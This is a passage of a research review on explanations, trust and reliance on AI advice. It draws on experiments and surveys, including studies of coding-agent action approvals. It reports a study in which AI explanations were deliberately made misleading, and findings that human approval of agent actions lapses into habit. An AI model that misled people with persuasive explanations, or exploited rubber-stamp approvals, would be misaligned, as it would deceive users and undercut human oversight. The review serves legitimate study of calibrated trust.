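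Answering first, in a two-step workflow, reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment but increased it in Spillner and colleagues'. This difference is harder to explain. Buçinca and colleagues compared the two-step workflow with a one-step workflow that included explanations. If those explanations misled people, removing them could account for part of the reduction. But this can't explain why the results differed in direction, because Spillner and colleagues found more overreliance with two steps even when neither group saw explanations.

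Low motivation does not explain this result well either. Spillner and colleagues point out that people who did not care about the task would probably copy the AI in a one-step workflow and keep their first answer in a two-step workflow. This would have made the two-step workflow look better at preventing overreliance, not worse.

The lack of feedback may have contributed. People who do not learn the correct answers tend to judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. A two-step workflow makes this agreement obvious, because each person has just recorded her own answer. After the AI has matched several of her answers, she may trust it enough to defer to it when it disagrees. If this explanation is right, showing people the correct answers should reduce the problem, but neither experiment shows whether it does.

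The task may also matter, because the handler can see rust in a photograph but nobody can confirm from a second-year student's grades that he will drop out. People who think first and reach only an uncertain guess may welcome the AI's recommendation as a second opinion. The AI was also wrong about the same four students for all participants, so the result could partly depend on those students.

Another experiment found substantial overreliance in a two-step workflow. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions about meals for managing diabetes. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer without an explanation and could change their own. When the AI was wrong, people whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one 46% of the time (94 of 203 cases). The experiment had no one-step group, so it cannot show whether answering first made overreliance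 more or less common.

### Explanations that depend on current trust

A tool could also choose what to show based on how much the person currently trusts it. If the handler has lost confidence after a bad week, reasons supporting the next recommendation might stop her from dismissing it too quickly. If she has begun to accept everything, reasons against the recommendation might be more useful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason tested this idea with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

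Each doctor worked through 30 problems in a two-step workflow. They learned the correct answer after each problem and rated their trust in the simulated AI from 0 to 10. When a doctor and the AI initially disagreed, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

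The researchers then changed what people saw at moments of low or high trust. They tested the explanations with both groups of participants but tested the delays only on science questions.

| Trust before the recommendation | What the tool did | Effect at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or lower | Gave reasons for its answer | Underreliance fell by 13–31% |
| 9 or 10 | Gave reasons why its answer might be wrong | Overreliance fell by 10–23% |
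| 4 or lower | Displayed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking | No clear improvement |
| 9 or 10 | Made people wait ten seconds before their final answer | Overreliance fell |

Accuracy also improved at these moments when the tool gave reasons for or against its answer. Giving the same reasons on every problem helped less, and doctors who always saw supporting reasons were less accurate than those who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw supporting reasons every time came across many misleading ones and stopped trusting them. This is better evidence that timing matters than a comparison between an explanation and none, because the researchers changed when people saw the reasons and kept the content similar.

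In a further test with 60 people and a real language model, the tool gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

Something other than the explanations could have caused some of these effects. People who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before answering, to encourage them to read. The delay alone probably does not explain the fall in underreliance, because the message about thinking did not help. But a pause alone reduced overreliance when trust was high, and it may account for part of the benefit of any explanation that slows people down. Explanations could also change how much people trusted the AI later, so moments of low trust may not have been comparable between groups.

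The tool needs an estimate of how much a person trusts it, which is hard to get in practice. The participants reported their trust after every problem, but doing this would soon annoy a handler with hundreds of claims. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier outcomes, such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of .51 with people's ratings on new data, but no method was good at identifying moments of very low or very high trust.

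Low trust can also be justified. Doctors working alone were right 74% of the time and the AI about 71%, so a doctor could reasonably doubt that it would improve her diagnoses in general. The supporting reasons still helped doctors decide when to follow the AI, and the improvement in accuracy is better evidence of this than a rise in trust would have been.

### Explanations around an error

Trust often falls after people notice an error, so designers may want to explain more at that point. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a baggage-screening experiment to study explanations shown before, during and after errors. The 280 people in the analysis each examined X-ray images of 39 bags with the help of an AI that looked for objects such as guns and knives. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, made three obvious errors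 in a row, and was right about the last 24. Participants learned the truth about a bag only if they opened it, which took ten seconds.

Some participants saw an explanation for every bag, some only for difficult bags, and others only when they asked for one. The timing did not significantly affect how often people agreed with the AI or how accurate their decisions were, but it did affect self-reported trust. After the last bag, people who had received explanations on request or only for difficult bags considered the AI more dependable than people who had seen one every time. The on-request group also trusted it more than those who had seen one every time.

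Constant explanations may have tired participants or drawn attention to the AI's faults, as Wang and colleagues suggest. But the researchers left eight people out of the on-request groups because they had not opened explanations both before and after the errors. Participants who always saw explanations could not be excluded for this reason, so the on-request groups may have ended up with more people who were interested in the AI. The researchers also analysed the 12 trust questions separately, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance.

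The type of explanation mattered most during the errors. Some participants saw a map of the area that had influenced the AI, while others saw similar objects from its training data. People who saw similar objects agreed with more of its wrong results and made less accurate decisions. These examples came only from the category the AI had chosen, so if it mistook a harmless object for a knife, the person saw two real knives, which made the error look more reasonable. A map could show that the wrong area had influenced the AI.

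People asked for explanations more often when the AI raised a false alarm, but less often when it missed a dangerous object. In the second case, the explanation showed only that the AI had found nothing suspicious. People also asked less often after these errors than before them. A tool that explains only on request may therefore leave people without an explanation when they have most reason to doubt it.

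After the errors, agreement with the AI returned to about its earlier level. Among people who saw explanations, most ratings of trust also ended higher than they started. But explanations apparently weren't needed for agreement to recover, since it followed a similar pattern in the groups that never saw any.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* tests explanations given after an error more directly. Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 South Korean adults imaginary investment advice in three rounds. The advice was good in the first and last rounds, but for about two-thirds of participants, the investment recommended in the second round lost money. Half of these people then read an explanation attributing the loss to factors such as a decline in biotechnology shares and too narrow a choice of investments. Some participants had a human adviser instead of an AI, but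 this did not significantly affect how trust changed over the rounds.

| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| A loss, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| A loss without an explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

Han and Ko conclude that explanations helped repair trust, because people who read one regained more trust between the second and third rounds. But the two groups that had seen a loss ended with almost the same trust, so the group that recovered more must have had lower trust in the second round, before reading the explanation. Its larger recovery is therefore weak evidence that the explanation worked. If explanations did raise trust in the third round, the effect was probably no more than about 0.3 points.

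### Whether people should have trusted the system again

Trust that returns after an error is useful only if the system is reliable. The AI in the baggage experiment was largely reliable because the researchers had arranged for it to be right about 36 of the 39 bags (92%) and to make no more mistakes after the three errors. Wang and colleagues warn that restoring trust may not help in practice when a system is likely to make more errors.

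The financial experiment gives less reason for renewed trust. An ideal learner who started with a belief of 0.7, with the weight of ten past cases, would be at 0.727 after the first success and fall to 0.692 after a loss and another success. People who saw a loss without an explanation instead finished with slightly more trust than in the first round. The difference could be due to chance, and a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, but the adviser's record does not explain the rise. Han and Ko suggest that people may have become more comfortable with the format of the advice. The experiment also measured only participants' ratings of their trust, satisfaction and intention to use the adviser again, so it does not show what they would have done with their own money.

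Whether an explanation should restore trust depends on what it reveals about future errors. Suppose the handler's tool has approved a fraudulent hail claim. If she learns from the explanation that the tool cannot tell old, rusty dents from fresh ones, she has reason to check its advice on hail more carefully but no reason to doubt it on collisions. If she learns only that the error came from an unusual claim, she might trust the tool as much as before and miss the next fraudulent claim for old dents.

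A better test would give two groups the same explanation for an error, then let the system improve for one group and repeat its mistake for the other. The researchers could measure trust and reliance right after the explanation, before either group had seen much of the system's later performance, and again once they had. A rise in trust at the first measurement would show that the explanation was persuasive, and the later measurement would show whether people adjusted their trust to how well their system performed.

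## Whether the effects of explanations last over repeated use

An explanation could affect the claims handler's trust for a day, for a month or for as long as she uses the tool. By the updating formula, the lift that an introductory talk gives to her starting belief shrinks as outcomes accumulate. If the talk puts her 0.10 above a colleague who missed it, with S = 10 for both, the difference left after n outcomes is:

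remaining lift = 0.10 × 10 / (10 + n)

The lift falls to 0.05 after 10 outcomes and to 0.02 after 40. After a busy month of 300 outcomes, it is about 0.003, far too small for either of them to notice.

Other effects of explanations need not fade. If a reason beside each recommendation makes the handler more willing to accept it, the reason could have the same effect on the 300th claim as on the first. An explanation's effect could even grow if it changes how she interprets mistakes. Suppose she and her colleague both start with a belief of 0.7 and use a tool that is right on 80% of claims. She has read an account of why the tool sometimes errs, so she counts each error as only half an error. Their beliefs move further apart as they see more errors.

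| What the explanation does | Difference at the start | After 10 outcomes | After 40 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her starting belief | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Makes her more willing to accept each recommendation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Makes her count each error as half an error | 0 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

These figures only illustrate the possibilities, and people are not ideal learners. But they show that experiments should check whether the gap between people with and without explanations narrows, stays the same or widens. Few experiments run long enough to tell. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that most research on decisions with AI advice takes place in single sessions, with all measurements made straight afterwards.

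### Within a single session

In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) measured trust repeatedly during a task instead of only at the end. Fifteen postgraduate students and university staff sorted passages of an interview transcript into categories with a program called AutoCoder. After sorting three passages by hand, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the program to help with the rest. AutoCoder then sorted the remaining passages, and participants checked its choices and corrected those they disagreed with. They rated their trust again at regular intervals over the next 60 to 90 minutes. Only one of the two groups could see which words and punctuation had led to each choice.

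With explanations, trust in the program rose until the middle of the task and then fell back to its starting level. Without them, trust started low and declined. While they worked, people with explanations mostly discussed whether the program's choices were right. One said midway that it was "really, really getting there", then decided at the next rating that he had been too optimistic. People without explanations complained that they could not work out how the program made its choices.

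The rise and fall in trust does not seem to be an initial belief wearing off, because participants gave their first rating before they saw any explanations. Perhaps the explanations helped people see that the program was learning from their corrections, so they expected it to improve and lost trust when it seemed to get worse. If so, the explanations made people pay more attention to the program's record.

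The evidence for these patterns is weak, though. Holliday and colleagues illustrate them with two people from each group, whom they chose because their comments were the most revealing. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers argue that a single questionnaire at the end would have hidden the effect of explanations. That would be true if the patterns were real, but with only 15 participants, the patterns could easily have arisen by chance.

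Both *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* and *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the effect of an explanation depends on the AI's accuracy. Participants estimated jail terms for 20 criminal cases with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was either highly accurate or much less accurate, and it gave either human-like or more abstract explanations. When the AI was accurate, self-reported trust grew over the 20 cases and reliance did not decline.

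In the earlier paper, human-like explanations did not affect trust overall, but they raised trust in the accurate AI. The later paper reports the same pattern for reliance, which human-like explanations increased only when the AI was accurate, and a replication gave similar results. This is encouraging, because explanations that merely persuaded people should have increased reliance on the inaccurate AI too. Repeated use may have protected people by giving them time to notice that its advice was poor. But both groups saw explanations, so the experiments do not show what would have happened without them. The overall advantage of human-like explanations also does not show whether their effect was larger on the first case or the last.

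The 2024 paper describes one way a brief effect might last. Participants' trust on earlier cases predicted their trust and reliance on later ones, and earlier reliance predicted later trust. An explanation that led someone to follow the AI's advice on the first few cases could therefore still have an effect long after they had forgotten the explanation. However, the same correlations would appear if some participants were more trusting than others throughout.

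In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) found that trust carried over much less from one task to the next. More than 200 people completed a series of tasks with AI answers and explanations. Some answers were correct and came with honest explanations, while others were wrong and came with explanations designed to mislead. Participants reported almost the same trust in both. Their trust on each task depended mainly on that task's explanation, and little on what they had seen before. Noticing several misleading explanations gradually lowered trust, but a run of honest ones restored it.

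This is the clearest sign so far that explanations can affect people anew each time. It is also worrying, because misleading explanations could keep influencing people even if no single one has a lasting effect. Someone who recognized one bad explanation might be only slightly more careful with the next. However, the nearly equal ratings do not prove that the misleading explanations created the trust, since people might have trusted the wrong answers just as much with an ordinary explanation or none.

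Carry-over may have differed between the two sets of experiments because the advice differed. In the jail-term experiments, each participant used an AI of steady accuracy, so every case helped them judge the next. Fan and colleagues mixed honest and misleading explanations, which made earlier tasks less useful for judging later ones. Participants' overall trust in AI changed little over the experiment, although a sizeable minority trusted AI less afterward and a smaller group trusted it more.

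Practice alone does not seem to correct poor calibration. The people who rated 15 predictions about skin lesions without learning the outcomes were not detectably better calibrated by the end.

### Over days and weeks

In *Trust Development and Explainability*, Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues (2024) had participants use a study assistant called PLANT on seven working days. Each day, PLANT presented the most relevant parts of a text about new technology, and participants then took a five-question quiz on the text and rated their trust. They believed that an algorithm chose the passages, but the researchers had chosen them. Only some participants could open an explanation, which was a short description of how the system supposedly worked.

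On the fourth day, some participants in each group received a faulty recommendation. Those with explanations also received a notice that one of the system's models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now fixed. They could press a button for details, including which passages the system should have recommended.

On the first day, trust averaged 86.2 out of 100 with explanations and 85.0 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Judging by how much individual ratings varied, the results are compatible with anything from a drop of about three points to a rise of about five. A large initial effect is therefore unlikely, so there was probably little effect to fade. Among people who never received a faulty recommendation, explanations also had no detectable effect on trust over the rest of the week.

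This supports the view that a system's record matters more than its explanations, but the experiment was not an ideal test of initial trust. Participants first rated the system after a full day's use, and average ratings were already around 85, which left limited room for explanations to raise them. The description also explained the system in general, not each day's choice of passages. Giving a new reason every day could have had a more lasting effect.

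The faulty recommendation lowered trust. On the fourth day, trust averaged 74.4 among people who received it and 86.7 among those who did not. By the next day, trust among those who received it had recovered to 84.8 with explanations and 79.7 without. That difference was not statistically significant, but trust rose significantly more between the two days with explanations than without. Zafari and colleagues see a tendency for explanations to speed up recovery, although they count their prediction as unsupported.

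The tendency is weaker than it looks. Averaged over the two days, trust was about the same in both groups, so the group with explanations must have had lower trust on the fourth day. The experiment on investment advice had the same problem. The notice may have drawn attention to a fault that other people overlooked, since some participants said in later interviews that the malfunction had not bothered them. The notice also said that the fault had been fixed, which gives even people with no interest in the cause a reason to trust the system again.

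The researchers also interviewed 18 participants and held a group discussion. Several people said they would like explanations to be available even if they never opened them. Zafari and colleagues suggest that a system can seem more trustworthy just because it offers explanations, which would resemble the effect of citations that readers do not open. The evidence is mostly these comments, because the ratings showed no significant overall benefit from having explanations available. If the effect is real, it could last as long as the button stays on the screen, although unopened explanations cannot help people catch mistakes.

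In a longer experiment in Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), participants planned deliveries with AI advice in four sessions over two weeks. The experiment varied how well the AI performed, how it was presented and how uncertain the task was. Kahr concludes that early experiences can anchor people's behaviour, so that they rely on a system too much or too little for a time after its performance changes. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with an AI, which may not always be appropriate. First impressions also affected people on the housing website, but the effect was not permanent.

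If users anchor on their first impression of a tool, an early explanation would have more influence than the formula predicts. A handler who follows the tool closely in her first week because of a good introduction might keep doing so even after the tool's record no longer justifies it. The thesis's experiments cannot show whether this happens, because the ones on explanations lasted a single session and the four-session one did not vary the explanations.

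In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period that began with an explanation. They surveyed 71 computer science students about GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code and answers questions about it. About half the students had never used Copilot. In an 80-minute lecture, the instructor spent ten minutes explaining how such tools work, including their training data and why the same request can produce different answers. The students then watched demonstrations and tried a small task. Afterwards, they had ten days to add a feature to a large existing program with Copilot's help.

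Students' average trust in Copilot rose during the study. Their reasons included seeing it produce correct code, understanding how it used the surrounding program and learning the basics of the technology. Wrong suggestions were one of the main reasons for losing trust. After the project, many students stressed that a competent programmer still had to check or correct Copilot's work. They had apparently come to trust it more while also learning some of its limits, which people need to know to calibrate their trust.

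The increase in trust did not disappear within ten days, but this is weak evidence that the explanation had a lasting effect. All the students heard the lecture, so there was no comparison group. Ten days of mostly useful suggestions could have kept trust high even if everyone had forgotten how the technology worked.

### Over months and years

Studies of long-term use rarely isolate the effect of explanations, because researchers usually observe people using the tools they already have and cannot compare them with similar people who see no explanations. These studies still show how much trust and reliance can change after the period that most experiments cover.

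Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years, in some cases since its introduction. The experts had come to trust the system although they could describe its flaws in detail. Frequent efforts to improve the system hindered trust because each change made it harder to understand and control. The experts also overrode some of its correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. These overrides would count as underreliance on the usual measures, which are based on accuracy and don't account for that goal.

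Their difficulty with updates suggests that explanations could become useful again long after the first day. After a major update, the handler's 300 outcomes come from an older version of the tool. If she treats the new version as almost unknown, an explanation of what changed could affect her trust as much as the talk did on her first morning. The interviews make this plausible but do not test it.

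Trust can both rise and fall over the long term. Zhang (2026), in *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, surveyed 524 Chinese university students about generative AI every six months from June 2024 to December 2025.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.38 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Perceived usefulness | 5.24 | 4.12 | 4.14 | 4.65 |
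| Concerns about the technology, such as misleading answers | 6.08 | 5.46 | 4.71 | 4.02 |

Trust fell over the first year but was slightly higher in the last survey than in the first, so a study that stopped after a year would have concluded that trust falls with experience. In the first half of 2025, trust stayed low while concerns about the technology fell sharply, so people can worry less about a tool's faults without trusting it more.

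Zhang did not test explanations, and the first survey did not measure initial trust, because 47% of the students had already used generative AI for more than six months. The tools improved greatly during the study, so the students may have been responding to better answers as well as to their growing experience. Students' trust in the first survey predicted whether, 18 months later, they intended to keep using AI. But the analysis did not account for their intentions at the start, and students who already planned to keep using AI may have trusted it more for that reason.

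Both Zhang's survey and the interviews rely on self-reports. Some of the largest records of behaviour come from coding agents, which are AI tools that write software and take actions such as running commands or changing files. In their usual manual settings, these agents ask the user to approve each action that could have side effects. These requests resemble explanations in that the user has to read and judge the same kind of text repeatedly, although they are not explanations themselves.

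An analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggests that users give it more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that new users let the agent act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, people who had used it for at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

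Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take an action but rejected 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. Users were not necessarily careless in approving so many requests, since most are probably harmless. The difference does show that people who approve almost every action still use their judgement on other questions. A plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted, while a request may show only one technical command. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces most requests, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

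### Learning, habit and dropout

When experienced users trust a tool more or check it less, they may have learned how reliable it is or fallen into a habit, or the people who trusted it least may have stopped using it. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by following individual users over time.

| Cause | What happens | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The handler adjusts to what the tool does well and badly | She relies on it more for collisions and less for hail |
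| Habit | She accepts recommendations without considering them | She misses obvious mistakes even when a lot is at stake |
| Dropout | Colleagues who distrust the tool stop using it | Average trust rises, but no individual's trust does |

Someone who has learned when to follow the tool may no longer need to read its explanations, but someone who has stopped reading them out of habit could still benefit from them. Researchers could separate the two cases by removing the explanations for half the people in an office after a month and inserting a few wrong recommendations. If the explanations had taught people the tool's weaknesses, they should still catch the kinds of mistakes they had learned about. If people had been using each explanation to judge the recommendation it came with, they should immediately start to miss more mistakes. If everyone had stopped reading, removing the explanations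 would make no difference.

De Jong suspects that habit will weaken many attempts to make people think about AI advice. People who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, as they do with computer warnings. They could also stop thinking about explanations that always have the same format. The handler might read "policy began nine days before the accident" with interest the first time, but barely notice a similar line after seeing 200 of them.

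Anthropic's test is mostly consistent with this. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to use the coding agent in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command that would not really run. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had answered 50 or more requests.

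Habit is a natural explanation for the decline, but learning could produce it too. Suppose a tester starts out believing that one request in ten is dangerous, and gives that belief the weight of ten past cases. After 50 harmless requests, an ideal learner would put the risk at 1 / 60, or 1.7%. The expected benefit of checking the next request would then be a sixth of what it was, so checking may no longer seem worth the effort. Tiredness could also play a part. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. About 83% approved the command even early in a session, so a habit that developed during the test cannot explain most of the approvals. Many testers may not have cared, because the code was not their own.

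Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, report findings that are harder to explain by learning alone. They surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or connecting to the internet, without close review. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote.

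In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither. The association remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents people hear about and how many requests they approve. Knowing about a risk apparently does not guarantee that people will review later requests carefully. However, the survey relied on self-reports, and developers who know more about security may also be more willing to admit their lapses.

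Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This fits the view that people check more when they have something concrete to check, although careful developers may be more likely both to inspect code changes and to review actions closely.

Dropout can raise average trust even if no individual's trust changes. Suppose 100 handlers start using the tool, half rating their trust at 80 and half at 40, for an average of 60. If 25 of the distrustful handlers stop using it, the average among those who remain rises to about 67. Dropout could explain some of the difference between new and experienced users of Claude Code, since people who disliked the agent are unlikely to have used it for 750 sessions.

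Long experiments also lose participants. Zafari and colleagues first ran their study over seven weeks, with one text a week, but only 13 of the 75 participants finished. They then shortened it to seven days and paid people for completing it, and 171 of 205 finished. In Zhang's study, all 524 students reportedly completed all four surveys, so dropout cannot explain why their trust recovered at the end.

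Explanations could also affect who stops using the tool. If they had persuaded the 25 distrustful handlers to keep using it, with their trust still at 40, average trust among users would have stayed at 60. A survey of current users would then find lower trust in the office with explanations than in the one without, even though the explanations had lowered nobody's trust and had kept a quarter of the staff using the tool.
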